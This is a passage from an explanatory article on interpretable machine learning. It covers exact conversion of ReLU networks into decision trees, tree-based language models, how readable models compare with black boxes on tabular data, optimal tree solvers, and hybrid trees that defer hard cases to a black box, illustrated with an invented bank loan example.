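Despite these obstacles, some trees match networks exactly. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes how to convert a ReLU network into a tree that always gives the same output, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network.

The method works because each ReLU unit is either on or off, depending on whether its total input is positive. Once we know which units are on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear formula. The tree tests the units one at a time, and each leaf contains the formula for one pattern of on and off units.

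For example, the unit in the first section that calculated 0.3 for the loan applicant is on if

2 × debt ratio − 0.1 × years in job + 0.6 × missed payments + 0.1 > 0.

This inequality becomes the top test of the tree. Suppose a unit in the next layer takes the first unit's output and subtracts 0.2. If the first unit is on, the second test is the same inequality with −0.1 in place of +0.1. If the first unit is off, the second unit's input is −0.2, so it is off too and that branch needs no further test. The tree therefore has three leaves rather than four.

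Removing branches that no input can reach sometimes leaves a small and informative tree. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to calculate x² for numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. The network's tree had 16 leaves, but inputs could reach only five. The remaining thresholds were −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. They are not symmetric around zero, so a reader can see immediately that the network had not learned the symmetry of x².

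The parity network also becomes a small tree. All 20 of its units depend on the same sum, so the tree has 21 leaves, with tests such as "are more than five of the bits 1?" The bound of 2ⁿ leaves applies to trees that test one bit at a time, and a tree that tests the right combination of bits can avoid it.

Most networks do not have such convenient structure. Each unit can double the number of leaves, so a layer with 64 units can produce 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. The number of branches that inputs can reach depends on the number of features. With three features, 64 units can divide the input space into at most 43,745 regions, so inputs can reach at most that many branches. With 64 or more features, inputs may be able to reach all 2⁶⁴. Aytekin points out that the leaves will probably far outnumber the training examples, and suggests pruning the leaves that no example reaches.

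*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an algorithm called RENTT, which builds only the paths that the training data follow and can add others when new inputs require them. Extrapolating from smaller networks, the paper estimates that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory. An earlier exact algorithm would take more than 10⁵⁷ seconds.

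This solves much of the storage problem but does little for readability. The tree has one level for each hidden unit, so one prediction from the larger network could involve 10,000 tests, and each test may combine every input feature. Monke and colleagues accept that people may not be able to understand such a tree directly. They instead use it to calculate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Because the conversion is exact, these figures are faithful to the network.

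The conversion also has a limit that matters for language models. Smooth activation functions have no separate on and off states, and Aytekin notes that even one such unit would give the tree infinitely many branches. Many large language models use smooth functions. They are also mostly transformers, networks that combine information from different words through an operation called attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The method therefore gives no finite exact tree for them. (A later section covers approximate copies.)

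### Rewriting a tree as a shallow network

In the other direction, from tree to network, *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) finds that networks with a single hidden layer can reproduce a tree's decisions much more easily than its exact output.

A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, while a ReLU network's output can only rise along a slope. Kumar measures the complexity of a function by its Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight that an infinitely wide ReLU network needs to represent it. For a function of one feature that is flat at both ends, this is the total amount by which its slope changes. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a slope of 10, so the slope changes by 10 at the bottom and by 10 again at the top, for a total of 20. Narrowing the ramp to 0.01 raises the total to 200, and for a vertical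 jump the total is infinite.

Kumar proves that the total is also infinite for a tree with any number of features. Replacing each test with a ramp or an S-shaped curve usually leaves it infinite when the tree combines tests on several features. Blurring the whole function makes it finite, but Kumar's bound for this case grows exponentially with the number of features.

But a classifier's score only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. For any box-shaped region, such as debt payments between 20% and 40% of income and between five and ten years in the job, Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that reaches 1 inside the box and nowhere else. A shallow network can therefore make the same decisions as a tree while its score behaves quite differently near the boundaries. So even if the two agree on every decision, the network may not represent the tree's tests in any recognisable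 form. Kumar's theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer and leave open how deep networks compare.

### Trees that predict words

Language is difficult for trees because the next word can depend on a combination of many earlier words. Researchers still tried trees early on, mainly for speech recognition. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Ueberla, 1994) gives the example of a recogniser that cannot tell "peach" from "teach" by sound. A language model can choose "peach" if the previous words are "He ate the".

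In 1989 Lalit Bahl, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM grew a tree that predicted the next word from the previous 20, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It did somewhat better than a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it by counting three-word sequences. Ueberla's thesis reviews several existing types of language model, including decision trees and n-gram models, which generalize trigrams to sequences of n words.

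In 2024 another group returned to the idea with auto-regressive decision trees. An auto-regressive model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds it to the input before predicting the next. A tree that works this way can calculate parity without a million leaves, because it can output intermediate results and use them in later predictions.

Suppose the input is 20 bits followed by a 0. At each step, the tree compares the last token with the 21st token from the end, then writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The first step compares the first bit with 0, the next compares the second bit with the result, and so on. With three bits, the tree uses the 4th token from the end instead. If the bits are 1, 0, 1, it writes 1, then 1, then 0, and the final 0 is the parity.

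The lower bound applies to a tree that must give the answer in one pass, so this four-leaf tree does not contradict it. The tree runs 20 times, and the tokens it writes carry the result from one pass to the next. The 2024 work proves that auto-regressive trees can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if they may write enough intermediate tokens. However, the proof does not provide a way to learn such a tree, and ordinary text seldom includes the intermediate results.

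The researchers also trained such models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT models. Ensembles of trees with about 0.3 million parameters wrote coherent, grammatical text and outperformed a transformer with about 1 million parameters. This is a good result for trees, but at a very small scale, since even the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, has 124 million parameters.

These trees were also much less readable than the bank's. They worked in ensembles, and they tested numbers rather than words. The system turned each word into a list of numbers and averaged the lists, so a test might be whether the 37th number in the average was above 0.12. In further experiments on reasoning tasks, the trees received vectors from a trained transformer. The transformer had already done much of the processing, so we can infer little from these results about what trees can learn from text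 alone.

*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "tree" in another sense. Its "tree-gram" is a neural network that combines the vectors of neighbouring tokens in stages, and the tree is the order in which it combines them. On TinyStories, tree-grams came close to the best possible predictions for contexts of up to about 8 tokens. With longer contexts, up to 32 tokens, they fell behind deep transformers with the same number of parameters, although better training methods might reduce the gap. Each stage also contains a small ordinary network, and removing these networks made the predictions worse. These results give some evidence about how well a hierarchical structure can predict text, but a tree-gram, unlike a decision tree, has no chain of tests to read.

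### The largest attempts so far

The largest language model based on tests of individual tokens appears to be olifant, which van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues trained on up to 5 billion tokens in *Memory-based Language Models* (2025). Its top level tests the token just before the one it predicts, the next level tests the token before that, and so on, up to four tokens back. The design goes back to IGTree, an older kind of tree that *MBT* used to label words with their parts of speech.

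Every path is short and easy to read, such as "the last token is 'the' and the one before it is 'ate'". If the tree has no branch for the next token back, the pure version of the model uses the predictions stored at that point. The largest runs use a hybrid, which searches the remaining examples for the most similar contexts when it reaches such a gap. Van den Bosch and colleagues report results for the pure tree only up to 100 million tokens.

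The division of data described above severely affects olifant. When it uses only the previous token, its accuracy levels off at about 16%. Contexts of three, four and five tokens do better, but their accuracy hardly differed in tests with up to 100 million examples. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token contexts, so even 5 billion tokens of training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A network can use similarities between words to handle contexts that were not in its training data, but this tree cannot, because it treats "peach" and "pear" as unrelated values.

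Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. On that trend, accuracy would reach 39% at a trillion tokens, though this may be an underestimate because progress was faster beyond 1 billion tokens. Memory is a more immediate limit because the model consists of its stored data, and the largest versions already need about 256 GB to run. *Eco-friendly LLMs*, a master's thesis on the same methods, found that they were less accurate than GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are now several generations old.

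Branching itself scales to larger models. Feed-forward layers normally account for much of a transformer's computation. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with trees of neurons in a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. The sign of each neuron's weighted sum determines which neuron comes next, so fewer than 5% of the units in the new layers are active for any one token.

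The trees reduced accuracy modestly. After training on 26 billion tokens, the ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 15.8 on one set of test data, while versions with trees of depth 4 and depth 6 had 16.6 and 17.6. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The versions with trees are still about as hard to read as any other transformer. The signal follows a single path through each tree, as in a decision tree, but every test combines all the numbers that enter the layer, and the attention layers are unchanged.

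## Is there a trade-off at all on tabular data?

In tabular data, like the bank's loan records, each row is one case and each column holds a quantity that already means something, such as income or the number of missed payments. Much of the advantage large networks have with photographs comes from building useful quantities out of pixels, but in a table, people have usually done much of that work before training starts. The columns also have no natural order, so a network cannot exploit relationships between neighbouring columns as it can between neighbouring pixels or words.

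Whether readable models can keep up on such data depends on the comparison. Large forests and neural networks are both black boxes, so comparing them shows only which kind of black box predicts better, though people sometimes cite the forests' success as evidence for interpretable models. Comparing a single tree with an ensemble measures what is lost by using one tree. The bank's broader question is whether any readable model, such as a tree, an additive model or a points system, comes close to the best model of any kind.

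### Tree ensembles against neural networks

Tree ensembles long outperformed neural networks on tabular data. *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a well-known 2022 test by Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux. They trained both kinds of model on 45 medium-sized datasets, with around 10,000 training rows. Random forests and boosted trees performed better, even when the networks had a lot of tuning time.

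The three researchers then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed the outcomes, so that similar rows had similar outcomes, the trees lost accuracy and the networks hardly changed. This suggests that trees are better at learning abrupt changes. Useless extra columns harmed ordinary networks more than they harmed trees. When the researchers replaced the columns with mixtures such as 0.8 × income + 0.6 × age, the trees fell behind the networks. Splitting on a single column works well when each column means something by itself, whereas an ordinary network learns about equally well from the mixtures as from the original columns.

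Pretrained networks have since changed the ranking. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues presented in *Nature* in January 2025, is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. The bank would give it the 1,000 past loans, their outcomes and a new application, and the network would make a prediction in one pass without changing its weights. On classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of earlier methods tuned for four hours.

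TabArena, a benchmark updated as new models appear, started in 2025 with 51 datasets. In the first results, boosted trees were still strong, but ordinary networks had caught up when they were given enough time and several were combined. Pretrained networks did best on the smaller datasets. TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained network released in November 2025, accepts up to 50,000 rows and, according to its developers, beat tuned tree ensembles on TabArena. TabICL, a rival that Varoquaux helped to develop, extends the approach to hundreds of thousands of rows.

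These networks are as hard to read as any others, and they raise the accuracy that readable models have to match. A small tree that was as accurate as the best forest in 2022 may now be less accurate than the best black box.

### Why noise can favour simple models

There is also a theoretical argument that accurate simple models should often exist. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, base it on the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given kind whose training error L is within a margin θ of the lowest:

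L(model) ≤ L(best model) + θ.

Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. In the first section's invented bank example, the forest had the lowest error, at 9%. With a margin of 5 points, the set includes the 12-leaf tree (12%) but not the four-leaf tree (15%).

A large set of good models is more likely to contain a simple one. Suppose 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000. A calculation by Semenova and her co-authors implies that 526 simple models are then enough to include a good one with a probability above 99%.

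Noise enlarges the set. Suppose that illness, layoffs and other unforeseeable events reverse 20% of the loan outcomes at random. A model that had an error of L now has an error of

0.8 L + 0.2 (1 − L) = 0.2 + 0.6 L.

The forest's error rises from 9% to 25.4%, and the four-leaf tree's from 15% to 29%. The difference shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, which brings the small tree within the margin. But the forest is still better, and 3.6 points may matter to a bank with a million customers.

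Noise also affects training, as Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue in four steps.

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors, which is L(1 − L). For the forest, it rises from 0.08 to 0.19, so an error rate measured on 1,000 loans is uncertain by 1.4 points instead of 0.9.
2. Models then fit more of the chance variation in the training data and do worse on new data.
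3. An analyst who tests the models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of all possible models is close to the best one, so an even simpler good model may exist.

Experiments support several of these steps. When the researchers reversed more labels in four datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) selected shallower CART trees. On 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the model class became more complex. The paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

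The fourth step compares simple models only with each other, so it does not show that they match complex ones. The evidence that they do comes from the analyst's test in the third step. If that test favours the complex class, the argument ends at that step.

### Where the argument can fail

Some outcomes contain little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of labels that a complicated function determines exactly. The formula above also ignores the effect of noise on training, so the link between noise and a large set of good models is less certain than the formula may suggest. Semenova and colleagues prove the link for one kind of linear regression, with noise in the features, but they acknowledge that the evidence for the general case is mostly experimental. In their experiments, they reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number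 of good trees rose on average.

Even when the data are very noisy, a simple model must be able to approximate the complex ones to perform as well as they do. Rudin states this as a separate condition. For example, if 20% of the labels in a parity problem are flipped at random, a network that computes parity has an error of 20%, while a small tree still does no better than guessing, with an error of 50%.

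The 2019 theorem deals with this by assuming that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in the model changes its error only slightly. Semenova and colleagues admit such conditions are hard to check for most methods and datasets. Nobody can directly check which models will be good on future data, either.

As a practical test, they instead suggest running several different algorithms and checking whether they perform about equally well. They tried this on 38 datasets with logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Wherever the Rashomon set was large, the five algorithms' accuracies were within about 5 percentage points of one another. But the algorithms sometimes performed equally well when the measured set was small, so similar accuracy suggests a large Rashomon set but doesn't prove it. A difference of 5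 points can also matter a great deal.

Even for datasets with a large set of good trees, only about 10⁻³⁷% of all trees with seven levels were good. The share is this small mostly because the total includes every way of labelling the leaves. A full tree of this depth has 128 leaves, and if each gets a random yes or no, the chance that all 128 get the better label is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%. A sizeable share of the trees with sensible labels could therefore be good.

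### How solvers find small trees

Even if a good small tree exists, someone has to find it. CART has no way of telling how far its result is from the best possible tree. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced a solver called GOSDT (pronounced "ghost"), which minimises

error + λ × number of leaves.

λ is the penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 1 percentage point, the bank's four-leaf tree has a total of 15 + 4 = 19, and the 12-leaf tree has 12 + 12 = 24. At 0.1 points per leaf, the totals are 15.4 and 13.2, so the larger tree now has the lower total.

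GOSDT avoids checking most trees one by one. Suppose each leaf adds 1 point to a tree's total, the best total so far is 19, and the solver is considering a partly built tree. Two of its leaves are final and already misclassify 170 of the 1,000 loans, which adds 17 points. The finished tree will have at least three leaves, so its total will be at least 17 + 3 = 20, and the solver can reject every tree that contains those two leaves.

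The solver also saves work by reusing results for groups of loans it has already processed. Testing debt first and job second can lead to the same 250 loans as testing job first and debt second, and the solver needs to find the best subtree for those loans only once. When the search finishes, the solver has proved that no tree has a lower total on the training data.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares CART and GOSDT on an artificial dataset, Monk 2, where CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT one with 9. The true rule is that exactly two of six features take their first value. There are 15 ways to choose the two, and a tree needs a separate leaf for each, so the 9-leaf tree cannot be exact and is optimal only for the chosen penalty per leaf.

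Numerical features make the search for an optimal tree much harder because each distinct value adds a possible threshold. One shortcut ignores thresholds between neighbouring examples with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) instead uses a boosted ensemble to guide the search. On data about criminal reoffending and credit, GOSDT guided in this way generally reached the same accuracy as a commercial program for optimal trees, but faster.

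Exact search still becomes slow with many features or deep trees. With 100 yes/no features and five levels of tests, the solver may have to solve up to 200⁵, or 320 billion, subproblems. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) found that most of this computation goes into choices that matter little. A poor test near the top affects everything below it, but a greedy choice near the leaves is usually almost as good as the best one.

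Their algorithm SPLIT therefore searches the top levels thoroughly, assuming that CART-like greedy choices will complete the tree. It then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. LicketySPLIT looks only one step ahead. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes how LicketySPLIT tries each possible split, completes both sides greedily and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the process on each side.

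This is enough to solve the two-bit parity problem that CART failed on in the previous section. LicketySPLIT tries one of the bits, and the greedy completion then finds the other. With three relevant bits, the greedy completion has to solve a two-bit problem and fails as CART did.

Babbar and colleagues tested the solvers on data about bicycle rentals in Washington, using trees with up to five levels of tests and therefore at most 32 leaves.

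| Solver | Search | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| GOSDT | Exact | 1,000 seconds |
| SPLIT | Thorough at the top, greedy below, then optimal subtrees | 10 seconds |
| LicketySPLIT | One step of lookahead at each test | 1 second |

The faster methods found trees with about the same balance of size and test error as GOSDT's. In earlier studies that the paper cites, the accuracy gap between greedy and optimal trees averaged 1–2 percentage points, but was as large as 10 points on some datasets. Better search can therefore make small trees more accurate for their size, though usually only slightly.

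A related algorithm, RESPLIT, collects many near-optimal trees. On a dataset of home-equity loans, it returned 542 trees, 528 of which had a total within 1 percentage point of the best. A bank could choose among them for other reasons, such as avoiding a test that it could not justify to customers.

### Readable models against the best of any kind

Researchers have compared readable models with black boxes on many datasets for decades. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand used a public collection of datasets, which researchers still use, to show that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

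The credit-scoring company FICO held a competition on explaining credit decisions. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on the competition's data too. An additive model won the FICO Recognition Prize.

Among readable models, additive models often do better than small trees when many features each have a modest effect. As *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains, the curve for each feature can have any shape, which makes these models more accurate than linear ones.

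Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, with 68,500 runs in total, and examined the additive models' graphs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. An earlier comparison of five additive and six traditional models, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reached the same conclusion.

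"No strict trade-off" is a weaker claim than equal accuracy on every dataset, since a black box could still be more accurate on some. Kruschel and colleagues first released their study in September 2024, before the *Nature* paper on TabPFN, so their results are little evidence of how additive models compare with the newest networks.

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp set a stricter limit on readability, allowing readable models at most seven nodes, rules or coefficients. They compared decision trees, rule lists and logistic regression models of this size with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines on 90 datasets. They scored all models by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

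The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The difference was small on most datasets but very large on a few. On a few others, the readable models were far ahead.

The readable models did at least as well as the opaque ones on only 31% of the datasets, although many of their losses on the rest were small. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a version of the study for business readers, appears to reverse this result, reporting that a readable model sacrifices no accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets.

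The set-up probably favoured the black boxes slightly. The researchers chose the best model of each type by its score on the test data, and they had more black boxes to choose from. They also grew their trees with a greedy algorithm and tested no additive models, so more accurate readable models might close part of the gap. But they left out boosted trees, and their networks had only one hidden layer, so today's best black boxes might widen the gap again.

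### Where a gap remains

Rudin and her colleagues now write, in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), that well-optimised single trees can match black boxes mainly on noisy data. On other data, ensembles are often more accurate, and the paper proposes a hybrid for these cases, which the next section covers.

The INSEAD and Antwerp researchers also looked for dataset properties that predicted the size of the gap. The gap was larger when a linear boundary could not separate the two classes well, and smaller when the data contained more noise. Noise made both kinds of model less accurate, but it reduced the accuracy of the black boxes more. Both findings fit the theory, although a regression on 90 datasets is only modest evidence.

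Sometimes a gap comes from choosing the wrong kind of readable model. The previous section's rule about ten of 20 warning signs needs an enormous tree, but an additive model can represent it exactly. If a bank wants to accept applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, a tree with four leaves is enough, but an additive model without pair terms gets at least one of the four combinations wrong, an error of at least 25% if all four are equally common.

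The largest gaps occur when the outcomes are nearly free of noise and the rule is complicated. This fits Breiman's results, where a forest beat a single tree by 9 points on printed letters but by only about 1 point on noisy diabetes data. The letter data are also tabular, with 16 measurements per letter, but the correct letter is seldom in much doubt. Limiting the tree to a readable size would make the gap much larger. A tree with seven leaves can predict at most seven of the 26 letters, so if all letters are equally common, it is wrong at least 73% of the time.

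## Can a tree decide the easy cases and leave the rest to a black box?

In the first section's bank example, the forest is wrong about 9% of loans and the four-leaf tree about 15%. With only two possible outcomes, the models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they make the same prediction for at least 76% of applicants. For those applicants, the bank gains nothing by using the forest. It could let a tree decide their loans and use the forest only for the rest, if it can tell the two groups apart in advance.

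### Putting a price on deferral

A deferring tree is a decision tree in which some leaves are labeled "defer" instead of giving a prediction. Inputs that reach these leaves go to a black box. Coverage, as before, is the share of inputs that the tree decides itself. The error rate counts wrong predictions from both the tree and the black box.

Training has to balance the two. The usual method is to charge a fixed price λ for every deferred input and minimise

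number of errors + λ × number of deferred inputs.

With λ = 0.1, deferring ten inputs adds as much to the objective as making one error. Mathematicians call this a Lagrangian objective because it replaces a fixed limit on deferral with a penalty for each deferred input.

Suppose another tree sorts 1,000 cases into four leaves. The last two columns give the total penalty for deferring each leaf, which is the black box's errors plus the charge.

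| Leaf | Cases | Tree's errors | Black box's errors | Cost of deferring, λ = 0.1 | Cost of deferring, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 8 | 48 | 88 |
| B | 300 | 9 | 9 | 39 | 69 |
| C | 200 | 50 | 14 | 34 | 54 |
| D | 100 | 30 | 12 | 22 | 32 |

Each leaf can be settled separately by comparing the total penalty for deferring with the number of errors the tree makes there. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is lower than the tree's errors for C (34 against 50) and D (22 against 30). Deferring those two leaves cuts errors from 97 to 43, so the error rate drops from 9.7% to 4.3%, with 70% coverage. The black box alone would also make 43 errors, so in this example the bank can read 70% of the decisions without losing accuracy. At λ = 0.2, the penalty exceeds the tree's errors in every leaf, so the tree defers nothing and the error rate stays at 9.7%.

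Setting a penalty for each deferred case can miss useful compromises. Leaves C and D both save 0.18 errors per deferred case, so they stop deferring at the same penalty. If the bank could accept deferring only 10% of cases, it would want D alone to defer, for an error rate of 7.9%. With a limit of 20%, it would choose C alone, for 6.1%. No penalty singles out either option, because at exactly 0.18, deferring at C, D, both or neither gives the same total of errors and penalties. The bank can find these options by setting a hard limit on deferrals instead. For a finished tree this is a knapsack problem, in which each leaf has a size (its cases) and a value (the errors saved), and the aim is to fit the most value within the limit.

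Schwartz and colleagues show that penalizing each deferral instead of setting a hard limit can, in principle, greatly reduce accuracy. They construct a dataset of seven points on which a tree with one test can defer 0, 3, 4 or 7 points and then makes 3, 2, 1 or 0 errors, respectively. With a penalty of λ per deferred point, deferring three points gives a total of 2 + 3λ. This is no more than the total for deferring none, 3, only if λ is at most 1/3, and no more than the total for deferring four, 1 + 4λ, only if λ is at least 1, so no penalty leads to that choice. Someone who can defer at most three points must then defer none and accept three errors instead of two, a loss of 14 percentage points. In larger versions of the dataset, the loss approaches 25 percentage points. On 13 real datasets, however, converting the same trees with a penalty instead of a hard limit reduced accuracy by less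 than 0.3 percentage points on average.

### From rule sets to deferring trees

Letting a classifier decline some inputs is an old idea. In 1970, C. K. Chow gave rejection a fixed penalty, and later methods pass difficult inputs to a human expert. These methods are meant to avoid mistakes, so the rule that picks out the difficult inputs can be unreadable. In a hybrid meant to be interpretable, people must be able to read that rule too.

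In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) built such hybrids from rules. They argued that a black box with the best overall accuracy need not be the best for every input, and that it is "overkill" for some. In their hybrid rule set, an applicant who satisfies any positive rule gets a yes, one who satisfies only negative rules gets a no, and the black box decides the rest. A second version uses a weighted sum with two thresholds. With a points system, for example, the bank might approve scores of 8 or more, reject scores of 3 or less, and use the black box in between.

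Wang and Lin call coverage "transparency". Their objective for rules adds a charge for every condition, so that the readable part stays small:

error rate + α₁ × number of conditions − α₂ × coverage.

The method needs only the black box's predictions on the training data, so a company could supply the black box without revealing how it works. A random search finds the rules by repeatedly adding or removing one and usually keeping changes that improve the objective.

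Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji ran this search repeatedly with the same settings in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) and found that it makes coverage hard to control. On income data, coverage jumped from 0 to about 50% as the penalty for deferral passed 0.01. They found a similar problem with companion rule lists, a 2020 method that gets several hybrids from one list by stopping after the first rule, the second rule and so on. In half of their runs on criminal reoffending data, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75%.

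HybridCORELS adapts an exact solver for rule lists. It rejects any list that covers less than a chosen share of the training data, then finds one among the rest that is provably optimal for its objective. One version trains the black box first, so the rules can take over where it makes mistakes. The other finds the rules first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the inputs the rules don't cover. If the specialisation setting is 2, those inputs count e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as the others. The black box still trains on all the data, because training only on a small remainder could make it overfit.

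Ferry and colleagues also argue that a hybrid could be more accurate than its black box. A simple model is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data, so it may do better on new inputs wherever it is adequate. But the more inputs it takes, the fewer remain for training the black box. Their upper bound on the risk of a large error is therefore tightest at some intermediate coverage, which rises with the amount of data and falls with the complexity of the black box. The bound is loose and assumes that a hybrid with no errors exists, so they advise users to find the best coverage by experiment. They report hybrids that matched or slightly beat their black boxes.

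### Three ways to train a deferring tree

Schwartz and colleagues extended the approach from rules and linear models to decision trees, with three algorithms.

The simplest method, CART-and-convert, grows an ordinary CART tree and then selects which leaves should defer to the black box, as in the example above. The black box has no influence on the tree's tests.

PI-CART changes the measure of impurity to also reflect how useful the black box would be in each group. Suppose a group contains 100 people who defaulted and 100 who repaid, and the black box predicts default for 90 of those who defaulted and 20 of those who repaid. The difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, measures how informative the black box is for this group. If this difference exceeds λ, the group's impurity is lower than its entropy, because deferral suits the group. Otherwise the impurity equals the entropy,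 as in ordinary CART. PI-CART therefore favours tests that separate groups where the black box is informative from groups where it is not, and it takes no more computation than CART.

PI-Branches searches for the tree with the lowest total of errors, penalties for deferring and a penalty per leaf. It adapts an existing exact solver, mainly by scoring both predicting and deferring at each possible leaf and keeping the lower score. It accepts only yes/no features and can run out of memory on larger datasets.

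The researchers intended CART-and-convert as a simple baseline, but it did almost as well as the other two methods. They trained each method at 20 penalty settings on 20 datasets, with trees of up to ten levels. PI-Branches ran out of memory on the two largest datasets. The researchers left three artificial problems out of the averages because greedy splitting is known to fail on them. They scored each method by the best accuracy it reached with at least a given coverage, averaged over all levels of coverage.

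On the remaining 15 datasets, CART-and-convert averaged 84.8, and PI-CART and PI-Branches both averaged 85.4. The methods scored within 1.2 percentage points of one another on ten of the datasets, and on five of those their scores were the same to one decimal place. Some small datasets had gaps of up to 10.9 points, but different methods came out ahead on different datasets. The experiment may understate the value of better search, because it reduced every numerical feature to a single test of whether the value was above or below the median. On Monk 2, one of the excluded problems, PI-Branches scored 72.5 and CART-and-convert scored at most 54.3.

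The choice between trees and rules also seems to matter little. Schwartz and colleagues compared the two at matched coverage on 13 datasets and found an average difference of under 1 point, with a difference of at most 0.4 points on each of the four largest. Nave Frost and colleagues, who proposed decision lists that defer some cases in 2024, had found that lists did better than trees, but they compared a single result from each method, at different levels of coverage.

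### Why converting an ordinary tree works

A theorem gives a partial explanation. Let R be the error rate of the CART tree if it never defers, and R* that of the best possible tree that never defers. At any given coverage, the converted tree's error rate exceeds that of the best deferring tree by at most

R(1 − 2R*) + δ + α.

Here δ measures how far the choice of which leaves defer is from the best choice for that tree, and α measures how much the black box's accuracy varies between regions. The comparison covers the trade-offs that can be reached by setting a penalty, and mixtures of those trade-offs.

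The proof is short if the black box is equally accurate everywhere and δ is zero. Let z be the cost of deferring one input, which is the black box's error rate plus λ. The converted tree can always defer nothing or everything, so its cost is at most the smaller of R and z. The best tree can defer selectively, but each leaf is wrong about at most half of its inputs. Deferring a leaf replaces its error rate with z, which leaves at least a fraction 2z of its original cost. The best tree's cost is therefore at least 2zR* (for z up to 1/2). The difference between these two bounds is greatest when z = R, where it equals R(1 − 2R*).

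If CART also finds the best tree that never defers, the bound becomes R(1 − 2R), which peaks at 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points, when R is 25%. More generally, if CART's error rate is ε above that of the best such tree, the bound is at most (1 + 2ε)²/8 + δ + α.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. A tree with an error rate of 9.7% can be at most 9.7 points worse than another model, and the theorem lowers that limit only to 7.8 points, even when ε, δ and α are all zero. In the four-leaf example, the black box's error rate ranges from 2% in leaf A to 12% in leaf D, so α alone adds at least 1.3 points to the 7.8. The experiments are better evidence that conversion works.

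The theorem does show when conversion should fail. Schwartz and colleagues created data in which the black box is always right if a feature z is 1 and guesses at random if z is 0. Since z reveals nothing about the label, ordinary CART has no reason to test it. A quarter of the labels are random noise to the tree, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, which is also the black box's overall accuracy. A tree that tests z can defer to the black box only when z is 1 and reach up to 87.5%. PI-CART and PI-Branches clearly outperformed CART-and-convert on these data, but the researchers have not yet found a real dataset with the same pattern.

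### A sequence of small trees

In a multistage defer tree, introduced by Heile and colleagues, a second small tree receives the cases that the first tree defers. The black box receives only the cases that every tree defers.

The first tree could have grown larger instead, but a second tree can need fewer tests because it treats all the deferred cases together. In the example above, suppose leaves C and D are on different branches and a test on savings would help with both. Of the 300 deferred applicants, 180 have large savings. A second tree predicts that they will repay and is wrong about 9 of them, where the black box would be wrong about 8. It defers the other 120 to the black box, which is wrong about 18 of them. The total error rate rises from 4.3% to 4.4%, but coverage goes from 70% to 88%.

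At λ = 0.1, the new test lowers the loss on these 300 cases from 56 to 39, a reduction of 17. If each test carries a penalty of 10, it is worth adding once in a second tree. The first tree would need it twice, under C and under D, for a total penalty of 20, which is more than the reduction.

Training proceeds in stages:

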